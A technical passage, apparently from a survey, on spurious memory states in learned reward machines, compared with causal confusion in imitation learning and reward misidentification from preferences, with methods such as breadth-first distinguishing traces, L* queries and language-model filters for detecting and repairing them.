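De Haan and colleagues also cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in a near-photorealistic video game. A network that received the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one that did not, with a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99 (lower is better). But when driving, it averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4 and had a distance score of 145 against 269. Testing on more recordings of the same expert would therefore have favoured the network that drove worse.

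### One network for every causal graph

Each of the *n* variables either is or is not a cause, so there are 2ⁿ possible graphs. De Haan and colleagues write a graph as a vector *G* of ones and zeros and train a single network for all of them:

π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G]).

Multiplying X by *G* element by element sets the variables that the graph marks as nuisances to zero. The second copy of *G* lets the network distinguish these variables from ones whose value is actually zero. Training draws a new random *G* each time, so the network learns to imitate the expert from every subset of the variables.

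The demonstrations alone do not show which subset is right, so the method intervenes in one of two ways. In policy execution, it runs π_G for an episode, records the total reward, and fits a linear model that predicts this reward from *G*. It tries graphs with higher predicted rewards more often and keeps the most probable one at the end. The linear model makes large searches feasible. The researchers described each Pong screen with 30 variables, which gives more than a billion possible graphs, but the linear model has only 30 weights and a constant.

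The other way is to ask the expert what they would do in selected states. The method collects states by running a mixture of the policies and picks those where the policies disagree most.

Policy execution nearly matched the unconfounded imitators on both control tasks after tens of episodes, and it found the correct graphs. GAIL, a rival method, needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on one of those tasks. Expert queries also worked on the control tasks, with far fewer questions than DAgger, the standard method of asking an expert to label the states an imitator visits. They did not help on the Atari games, where policy execution still did.

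The method depends on having variables that separate causes from nuisances. When the researchers mixed the three variables of one control task with a random rotation, the score fell from −137 to −145 after policy execution and from −140 to −165 after expert queries. They also added the misleading variable themselves and describe their test settings as synthetic.

### A policy that repeats its last action

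The closest parallel to a spurious memory state arises when an imitator needs memory. In driving, for example, a single camera image does not show how fast other cars are moving, so designers give the network several past frames. These frames also reveal what the driver just did.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin et al., 2020) calls the resulting failure the copycat problem. It proposes that the problem occurs only when the expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the imitator can easily recover past actions from its observations. Its example is a car waiting at a red light. The expert brakes at every step until the light turns green and then accelerates. A policy that repeats the previous action is wrong at only one step, so it is 99% accurate on a recording of 100 steps, but it never leaves the junction when it controls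 the car.

Wen and colleagues looked for copycats in six simulated robot tasks. The imitators saw joint positions from the two latest frames but no velocities. They then trained a separate network to predict each policy's next action from its previous nine. In every task, the imitator's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. On Hopper, the prediction error was about 0.0011 for the imitator and 0.0086 for the expert. Some HalfCheetah imitators never started to move.

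The history improved performance in five of the six tasks, so removing it would not have been a good remedy. On HalfCheetah, imitators averaged a reward of −38 with one frame and 820 with two. Wen and colleagues removed only the information in the history that encourages copying. Their imitator compresses the frames into a code, and a second network is trained to predict the previous action from the code and the current action. The imitator is trained to make this prediction less accurate. The code can keep information that the two actions share, because the second network already gets it from the current action.

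With this and a general penalty on the amount of information in the code, the HalfCheetah average rose to 1,250, close to the expert's 1,336. The Humanoid robot's score rose only from 565 to 671, far below its expert's 4,963, so copying was at most one cause of its poor performance.

The method did not transfer well to camera images. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang et al., 2022) tested it in CARLA, a driving simulator, where it did slightly worse than ordinary imitation. The paper's alternative trains a memory network to predict the *change* in the expert's action, *a*ₜ − *a*ₜ₋₁, so repeating the last action no longer gives the right answer. A second network combines the memory network's features with the current frame and chooses the action. Training the second network does not change the memory network, which prevents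 it from reintroducing the shortcut.

They also tested directly whether the policies relied on a misleading memory. They took moments when the car was moving and the policy chose to drive on, and replaced all the past frames with copies of the current one. This left the current scene unchanged but made the car appear to have been standing still. The last column of the table gives the share of cases in which the policy then stopped, though nothing in the scene required it. The other column gives the average number of successful episodes in dense traffic, on 25 routes in four kinds of weather.

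| Policy | Successful episodes | Stopped after the history changed |
|---|---|---|
| Current frame only | 13.1 | not tested |
| Past frames, ordinary imitation | 34.1 | 40.9% |
| Past frames, more weight on moments when the action changes | 41.9 | 23.0% |
| Past frames, residual-action method | 52.0 | 16.2% |

The equivalent test for a reward machine is to hold the environment's state fixed and change the machine's state. That is easier because a machine has only a few states and its table lists the reward for each. A driving network's memory is spread over many numbers, so Chuang and colleagues trained a small additional network to estimate the previous action from them. Its mean squared error was 0.048 for ordinary imitation and 0.075 for the residual-action method, which suggests that memory in the residual-action method held less information about the previous action.

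These evaluations used the same simulated town and weather as the demonstrations. In *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) argue that a recorded drive is a weak test because its continuation depends heavily on how it began. They took 3,888 real driving scenarios from the Waymo dataset, kept the first second of movement of each, and generated new destinations that might require a turn or a lane change. This gave about 9,100 test cases with the same histories but more varied goals.

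An imitation-trained planner reached its destination in 51% of the original cases and 21% of the expanded set. This drop is weak evidence of copying because the planner was given past movements and a map, but not the destination. Zhou and colleagues made the comparison fairer by following whichever of the planner's six predicted paths ended nearest the destination, which raised completion to 31%. They then added reinforcement learning and gave the new planner the destination.

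| On the expanded set | Reached goal | Collided | Left the road | Stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, path nearest the goal | 30.8% | 15.6% | 8.9% | 44.7% |
| Imitation plus reinforcement learning | 49.6% | 22.3% | 26.8% | 1.3% |

The combined planner rarely got stuck, but it hit other vehicles and left the road more often. Some of its gain may come from knowing the destination, so the benchmark does not show how much of the imitator's trouble came from copying.

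### A coincidence in the background colour

More recently, *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) traced this kind of error to individual demonstrations in experiments with a real robot arm. In the bookshelf task, the robot has to take out a particular book, pulling horizontally if nothing lies on top of it and vertically if another book does. The demonstrations contained equal numbers of both movements, but horizontal pulls occurred more often against a white background. In tests against a white background, the robot often pulled horizontally even with a book on top, which made that book fall. It succeeded in 44% of 25 attempts.

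CUPID estimates how the policy's expected return *J* would change if training gave slightly more weight to a demonstration ξ:

Ψ(ξ) = −∇*J*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇ℓ(ξ).

Here ℓ(ξ) is the policy's error in imitating ξ, *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training error, and the gradients are with respect to the network's parameters. Since nobody can compute *J* exactly, the method runs the policy, scores each run +1 for success or −1 for failure, and estimates how much each demonstration contributed to each action. Demonstrations that contributed mostly to failed runs get low scores. Agia and colleagues used 25 runs to curate the data, and the retrained robot succeeded in 84% of attempts.

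The failures were caused by the link between white backgrounds and horizontal pulls in the demonstrations. A competing method, which learned to distinguish the states in failed runs from those in successful ones, instead identified the cause as the stacked book, which was only correlated with failure.

This coincidence did not involve memory, since the background and the stacked book were both visible when the robot had to choose. The remedy also relied on less common demonstrations that broke the coincidence, such as vertical pulls against a white background. In the coffee task, similar reweighting could help a noise-tolerant learner that had dismissed a few traces of co or mo. But if the records contain only o and cmo, no reweighting can separate the coffee from the mail.

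### When the learned reward is confused

Preference-based reward learning lies between imitation and reward machines. The learner sees pairs of recorded runs, with a label for the better one in each pair, and fits a reward function *r*. The usual model gives the probability that run B is preferred to run A as

P(A ≺ B) = exp *r*(B) / (exp *r*(A) + exp *r*(B)),

where *r* of a run is the sum of its rewards. A reinforcement learning agent then trains on *r*.

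In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) use the term reward misidentification for a learned reward that predicts held-out preferences well but leads to bad behaviour when an agent optimises it. They trained rewards for three simulated robot tasks on 52,326 preferences generated from a known true reward. For each task, they compared an agent trained on the learned reward with one trained on the true reward. In cells with two numbers, the first is for the agent trained on the learned reward.

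| Task | Accuracy on held-out preferences | Learned reward earned | True reward earned | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

The learned rewards ranked the bad policies above the good ones in all three tasks, so the agents had optimised successfully and the learned rewards were at fault. The same pattern appears in the seven-move walk, where the mail-only machine predicts 0.53 for a route worth nothing.

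In the feeding task, the learned reward should have favoured a small distance between the spoon and the mouth, but it favoured a low signed difference between their positions. If positions in front of the mouth count as positive and those behind it as negative, the two measures agree when the spoon approaches from the front, as it did in nearly all the recorded runs. But a spoon 10 cm behind the mouth has a signed difference of −10, which is lower than the 0 of a spoon in the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

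Irrelevant inputs worsened the agent's behaviour, as they do in imitation learning. In the reaching task, removing joint angles and other features that did not affect the true reward greatly improved the agent's behaviour. Accuracy on held-out preferences was a poor predictor of behaviour throughout, and sometimes rose while behaviour deteriorated.

Tien and colleagues distinguish their problem from goal misgeneralization, which they take to require training on the true reward. This agrees with the component reading of the mail-seeking agent, whose policy learner trained on false rewards. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, connect causal confusion to goal misgeneralization more directly. They note that earlier work treated causal confusion mainly as a cause of complete failure, but that it can also make agents pursue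 the wrong goal.

One of their test environments can produce something close to a memory error. An agent carrying a glass of water has to reach a goal square. The water ripples when the agent moves and calms when it stops. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stays there, calm water coincides with success, so a learned reward function may reward the agent for standing still anywhere. The ripples record recent movement, so even a reward function with no memory can contain an error about history if that history leaves a visible trace.

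Their remedy, IMPEC, selects the recorded run whose ranking should most reduce uncertainty about the reward and places it in an ordered list of runs. On a version of the task with lava, agents averaged a true return of 17.7 with IMPEC and 8.7 with ordinary preference learning. Each average comes from five training runs. They differ mainly because ordinary preference learning settled on the wrong goal more often. Chen and colleagues describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong.

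### The errors compared

| | Causal confusion in imitation | Reward misidentification from preferences | Spurious memory state |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system learns | A rule for choosing actions | A reward for states and actions | A reward for histories of events |
| What misleads it | A correlate of the expert's action, such as the brake light | A correlate of the preferred runs, or the right feature in the wrong form | An event, order or count that happens to fit the recorded rewards |
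| More data of the same kind | Sometimes helps, but may take far more | 52,326 preferences were not enough | Helps against bad luck, but not against a fixed habit or layout |
| Effect of the learner's own actions | They change its later observations and break the correlation | The agent seeks states that the reward overrates | The agent seeks traces that the machine overrates and avoids those it underrates |
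| Appearance in deployment | Freezing, repetition or a competent wrong action | Usually competent pursuit of the learned reward | Usually competent pursuit of the machine's reward |
| What settles the matter | The expert's response when the variable changes alone, or the results of running rival policies | Comparisons between runs in which the features come apart | The true reward for a distinguishing trace |

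Where the error can show up depends on the effect of the learner's own actions. A driver that relies on the brake light fails even on the roads where the expert drove, because the light no longer indicates what it did in the recordings. A wrong reward machine, however, can work indefinitely in the building where it was trained.

Policy execution, which worked well for imitators, would therefore often fail to choose between reward machines. In the one-way corridor, agents following "mail reached" and "coffee fetched" earn the same true return. In the building with separate rooms, one trial of each agent would tell them apart, since their true returns are 0 and 0.66 at a discount of 0.9. The designer has to provide a building where the two goals diverge, whereas running a confused imitator's policy is enough to test it.

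A search over causal graphs is also limited for reward machines because it identifies which variables matter but not how the reward depends on them. Eight two-state tables fit the traces o and cmo. Two change state only on coffee, two only on mail, and four on both. If an oracle revealed that the reward depends on coffee alone, "coffee fetched" and "odd number of coffees" would both remain. The second has a spurious state even though it changes state only on the right event. The feeding robot's reward had a similar fault, since it used the right positions in the wrong formula.

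A reward machine can also be wrong when nothing relevant is hidden and the misleading event shares no common cause with the real one. The trace cmo records every relevant event in the correct order, and the mail may have been on the agent's route only by chance. In the imitation examples, the misleading correlation has a systematic source, because the previous action both lights the brake lamp and predicts the next action. Hidden information often contributes too. The copycat problem arises because a single frame does not show motion, so the imitator needs past frames.

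The comparison also fails when an imitator has no goal to get wrong. A HalfCheetah imitator that never leaves its starting position is not competently pursuing anything, so its failure is one of capability. The robot at the bookshelf is harder to classify because it performed a skilled horizontal pull in the wrong situation. To decide whether it had a different goal, an observer would have to find one that fits its behaviour across many arrangements of books.

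## Finding and removing spurious memory states

Someone watching the robot at the bookshelf would need to see many arrangements of books to work out its goal. Reward machines are easier to compare, because their tables give the reward for any sequence of events.

### The shortest distinguishing trace

A breadth-first search finds the shortest trace on which two machines predict different rewards. It runs both machines on the same labels and records the pairs of states they reach together:

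1. Put the pair of initial states in a queue.
2. Take the first pair from the queue and compare the two machines' rewards for every label. If they differ for some label, then the labels that led to this pair, followed by that label, form a shortest distinguishing trace.
3. Otherwise, follow each label in both machines and add every new pair to the end of the queue.
4. Repeat from step 2. If the queue runs out, the machines give the same rewards on every label sequence.

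Machines with n₁ and n₂ states have at most n₁n₂ pairs, so the trace has at most n₁n₂ labels. Grouping the states of both machines gives a sharper bound of n₁ + n₂ − 1. Two states share a group if they give the same rewards on every label sequence of length *k* or less. If the machines differ, there are at least two groups at *k* = 1, and each increase in *k* splits at least one group until the grouping stops changing for good. There cannot be more groups than states, so the splitting ends by *k* = n₁ + n₂ − 1.

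For "coffee, then office" and "mail, then office", the search starts with these pairs.

| Trace so far | Coffee machine | Mail machine | Rewards for o |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | No coffee yet | No mail yet | 0 and 0 |
| c | Coffee fetched | No mail yet | 1 and 0 |
| m | No coffee yet | Mail reached | 0 and 1 |

The shortest distinguishing traces are therefore co and mo. For "coffee fetched" and "odd number of coffees", the search finds cco, which has three labels, the maximum the bound allows for two-state machines.

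The search takes little compute. Two ten-state machines with 256 labels require at most 25,600 comparisons. A designer who has only one learned machine can get another by rerunning the solver with a constraint that excludes the first.

A designer who has a map of the building can also add the agent's position to each pair, which gives 108 × 2 × 2 = 432 combinations for two-state machines in OfficeWorld. In the building with separate rooms, this search finds the five-move walk to the coffee machine and then the office. In the one-way corridor, the search runs out of combinations, which proves that no run there can separate the two machines.

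### Obtaining the true reward

The search finds a trace on which the machines disagree, but it does not show which machine is right. If the trace is attainable, the agent can produce it, perhaps with a temporary reward for doing so. If not, a designer can build or simulate an environment where the trace is attainable, for example by moving the mail to another room.

A person can also say, without any run, whether taking coffee straight to the office should earn the reward. Three such questions are always enough to tell apart the eight two-state tables that fit o and cmo, if the first is about co, which splits the tables four to four. For the 54 three-state machines that tied on "coffee, then mail, then office", every strategy needs at least six yes-or-no questions in the worst case, because five answers can distinguish at most 32 machines.

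Noise makes a single answer less reliable. In the missed-coffee example, the faulty record mo with reward 1 forced the learner to add a third state. Deleting traces one at a time to see whether the machine shrinks does not isolate this record. Two states are enough after deleting any one of co, cmo, mmo and mo, so the test flags three correct traces along with the faulty one.

Repeating the walk from the mail to the office is more informative. If each record has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the majority of three repetitions is wrong 2.8% of the time, and the majority of five is wrong 0.9% of the time. Repetition does not help if the sensor misreads the same square every time.

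### Membership and equivalence queries

Angluin's L\* selects its own queries. It builds a table with histories as rows and continuations as columns, and uses a membership query to fill each cell with the output for that history followed by that continuation. Histories with identical rows share a state.

In the coffee task, L\* first queries o, co and mo. The row for c differs from the row for the empty history, so c gets its own state, while m shares the initial state. L\* then queries cco and cmo. The rows for cc and cm match the row for c, so L\* can propose the true machine. It submits this machine as an equivalence query, and the teacher either accepts it or returns a counterexample. The five histories it queried are exactly the characteristic sample for this task. An exploring agent rarely produces two of them, mo and cco.

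*Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (2020) applied this kind of active learning to reward functions. In *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2020) replace the teacher with an agent that answers the queries by acting. They report that this takes O(|Σ|*n*² + *n* log ℓ) membership queries and at most *n* − 1 equivalence queries, where |Σ| is the number of labels, *n* the number of states in the final automaton and ℓ the length of the longest counterexample.

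In the AFRAI-RL algorithm, a membership query checks whether a sequence of labels earns a particular sequence of rewards. The algorithm builds a temporary machine that gives a reward of 1 each time the next label occurs, and the agent trains on these rewards. If the query is still unresolved after a set number of episodes (500 in the experiments), AFRAI-RL records a provisional "no", which it reverses if the sequence turns up later. For an equivalence query, the agent follows the proposed machine until a real reward contradicts it.

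Those provisional answers can create a spurious state. The temporary machine does not penalise extra events, so if the mail lies on the shortest route from the coffee to the office, an agent trying to produce co will tend to produce cmo. AFRAI-RL would then record that co earns no reward, although it has seen a reward after cmo. The histories c and cm would get different rows, and the proposed machine would require the mail for a reward. Exploration eventually corrects this error if co is attainable. Otherwise the error can remain, because the algorithm's convergence guarantee, like JIRP's, covers only attainable label sequences. The guarantee also assumes correct labels.

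AFRAI-RL learned three OfficeWorld tasks, each a sequence of visits, in about 0.2, 1.8 and 4.0 million steps, averaged over ten runs. JIRP converged only on the third, after about 4.5 million steps. The paper's introduction describes the smallest improvement as 88.8% faster, but going from 4.5 to 4.0 million steps is a reduction of about 11%. These figures measure how soon the agent earned full reward in the training environment, and an agent can also do that using a machine with a spurious state.

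### Why sampling the training environment misses the important errors

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues (2024) point out in *L\*LM* that a real equivalence query is often impossible, so learners commonly approximate it by testing random sequences. A machine that is wrong on more than 5% of traces has less than a 5% chance of passing 59 independent tests. But if the tests come from the training environment, that error rate covers only traces from that environment. In the one-way corridor, "mail reached" passes every such test, however many are run.

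Random label sequences extend the test beyond the building, but long ones rarely reveal the error. Suppose each sequence has *n* events, each equally likely to be coffee or mail, followed by the office. The coffee and mail machines disagree only if all *n* events are the same, which happens in half of the sequences with two events but in only 1 in 512 with ten. Somebody also has to supply the true reward for sequences that cannot occur in the building.

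### Keeping several consistent machines

Candidate elimination is the other common substitute for an equivalence query. The learner finds two small machines that fit the data, queries a trace on which they disagree, adds the answer to the data and repeats.

This can fail if the learner compares only the smallest machines. For the task "coffee, then mail, then office" and the traces o, co and cmo, four two-state machines fit, and all of them wrongly predict a reward for mo. The shortest traces that distinguish them are mco and mmo, which both earn 0 in the true task. Querying these two traces eliminates every machine except the one that remembers reaching the mail only until the next event. If the learner stopped there, its unique smallest machine would still send the agent to the mail without coffee. Comparing that machine with the true three-state machine would immediately lead the learner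 to query mo, so the learner has to keep some larger machines in the comparison.

*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* uses candidate reward machines to choose questions about an expert's behaviour. It takes a sample of the candidates and looks for two histories that end in the same square but lead to different machine states in about half of the sample. It then queries the expert's action probabilities after each history. If the probabilities differ, the histories must lead to different machine states, which rules out the other half of the sample. If they are the same, the query rules out nothing.

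In tests on a 4 by 4 grid, the method chose up to 250 queries at each history length. In a pick-up and drop-off task, more than 150,000 candidates fitted the initial data, and the method kept 10,000. Using samples of 100, it recovered the true machine, apart from the names of states and labels, in all 15 trials by history length 12. In the four-room patrol task, it started from 1,152 candidates and, using samples of 200, succeeded in 29 of 30 trials by length 13. Random queries left an average of 378 candidates at that length.

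Choosing queries also reduced the memory needed for the patrol constraints from about 25 GB to 0.15 GB and halved the running time to about an hour. However, the proof that histories of length |*S*| × *k*² suffice applies to exhaustive data, so only these tests support the active version. In the tests, the method also had access to the expert's exact action probabilities, which real recordings only approximate. Since the method uses behaviour from one environment, it cannot distinguish machines that are policy-equivalent there.

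A set of candidates can also guide an agent that has to act before anyone answers. In the building with separate rooms, all eight tables that fit o and cmo predict a reward for the coffee, mail, office route. An agent that maximises its worst predicted return would take that route and earn 0.35 at a discount of 0.9. The direct coffee route would earn 0.31 more, but the mail route would earn nothing. Once the agent learns that co earns a reward, all the remaining tables predict a reward for the direct coffee route, so that one answer adds 0.31 to its return in every later episode. This strategy only works if the set includes a machine that predicts correctly. For example, all four two-state machines for the longer task would lead the agent straight to the mail.

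### Advice and language models as filters

A user's advice can rule out machines that fit the traces. Suppose the user states that once a visit to the office would earn the reward, no later event changes that. Three of the eight tables satisfy this rule: "coffee fetched", "coffee or mail reached" and "mail reached". If the user adds that the mail is irrelevant, only the true table remains. But a user who wrongly states that coffee alone is not enough eliminates the true table, and no trace from a building where the mail is on the only route will reveal the mistake.

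Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues gave a language model, Mixtral-8x7B, a description of the task and asked it membership questions. In their test, a robot on an 8 by 8 grid had to reach a charger while avoiding lava and, if it touched water, dry off before charging. The learner had two demonstrations, and some runs omitted the drying rule from the description. Each round allowed up to 32 questions and also drew new conjectured examples from the demonstrations.

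Many runs recovered the true automaton exactly when the learner had the model's answers, but without them it never matched the true automaton on a score that combined simplicity with fit to the demonstrations. Even when the description included every rule, the learner needed 5 to 15 rounds to find a good automaton, so the description did not replace the demonstrations. Some runs ended with automata that were nearly indistinguishable from the true one on that grid, and it is unclear how they would differ on another grid.

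The model also introduced a new source of spurious states. When it could answer only yes or no, it often gave an answer even though its reasoning indicated uncertainty, and the learned automata acquired features that neither the examples nor the description supported. Allowing "unsure" as an answer improved the results. Candidate elimination did at least as well as L\*, apparently because L\* made more irrelevant queries, giving the model more chances to produce unsupported answers.

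Other methods have a language model write the whole machine. Parac and Ardon (2026), in *RM-VLM*, tested this on 12 tasks with ten runs each. In 114 of the 120 runs, the generated machine gave the same results as an expert's on every trace, and in the other six it was malformed. When the model received the expert's list of events, all 120 machines were correct. The task descriptions were explicit (for example, visit a red triangle, then a green one, then a blue one), so the test measured translation, not the ability to notice a missing requirement. The agents then trained with expert-written machines, so their success rates do not reflect generation errors.

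Those success rates include labelling errors, because the same model also labelled the camera images. A robot that had to close a drawer and a window and lock both succeeded in 97% of episodes with true labels and 53% with the model's labels. Its success rate fell to 16% when the system treated the model's labels as certain instead of tracking probabilities over the machine's states.

Parac and Ardon reduce such errors by including physical preconditions in the machine, even if the task does not require them. If a drawer has to be unlocked before it can open, the machine must register the unlocking first, so a false "drawer open" label caused by noise cannot complete the task by itself. But in a room where the drawer has no lock, the extra state would act like a spurious one, and the machine would give no reward for opening the drawer, much as the coffee-then-mail machine gives none for coffee.

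In *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025), a model writes the machine and the code for its labelling function, a second model critiques them, and a person may correct them. If both models make the same mistake about the task, the second could approve a wrong machine. A better check is to compare the generated machine with one learned from traces, since the two are likely to go wrong for different reasons. If the model is given "bring coffee to the office" and writes the coffee machine, but learning from the traces produces the mail machine, the breadth-first search returns co as the sequence to ask the user about.

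### Reading the machine

The coffee machine has only two states and eight table cells, so a person can read all of it. Creus Castanyer and colleagues report that their generated machines are easy to interpret and modify. But a ten-state machine with 256 labels has 2,560 cells, and even with a small table the reader has to know that the mail should not matter. Someone who assumes that office deliveries include the mail will see nothing wrong with "coffee, then mail, then office". Asking this person whether delivering coffee alone should earn the reward is more likely to expose the error, because the question isolates the case in dispute.

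Event names can mislead even a reader who knows the task. Suppose the coffee machine always stood in the same corner during training, and the detector called "coffee" learned to recognise the corner. The table still reads "coffee, then office", as intended, but in a new building where the machine is elsewhere, the agent will go to the wrong place. The reader therefore has to test the labelling function as well as the transitions. When a method learns the labels too, as *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* does, the labels have no names, and the reader has to work out what each one means from the squares that share it.

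### Choosing a method and repairing the machine

The choice of method depends on what caused the error.

| Method | Causes it can address | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Agent produces the distinguishing trace | Small samples, habits of the agent or demonstrator | Extra runs, some of which fail the task |
| Person answers questions about traces | Small samples, habits, building layout | Attention, and wrong answers if the person misunderstands the task |
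| New environment | Building layout | Construction or simulation, plus true rewards there |
| Repeated runs | Independent noise | Several runs for each doubtful trace |
| L\* with an agent as teacher | Small samples, habits | Many episodes per query, and more queries as labels multiply |
| Queries about an expert's actions | Small samples, habits | Access to the expert's choices after unusual histories |
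| Several candidate machines | Small samples, and bias if someone can answer the questions | Repeated solving, and lower returns from cautious routes |
| Advice or a language model | Small samples, bias, some noise | New errors from the adviser or model |
| Inspection | Any cause the reader can recognise | Time, knowledge of the task and tests of the labels |

Once the true reward for co is known, the repair depends on the machine. In the coffee-then-mail machine, changing one cell so that the office gives a reward after coffee alone corrects every prediction. The state that records the mail becomes redundant, but it can stay if it helps the agent predict its observations. In the mail-only machine, the transitions have to change, because the empty history and c share a state and changing the rewards is not enough.

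Adding co to the traces and relearning the machine handles both cases. However, four of the eight two-state tables still fit o, cmo and co, so the new machine needs the same search for disagreements. The agent also has to discard or relearn any value estimates based on the old machine's rewards. With Prob-IRM, the designer should also delete the examples generated from the old machine, because they include co as an unfinished trace and would count against the correction.
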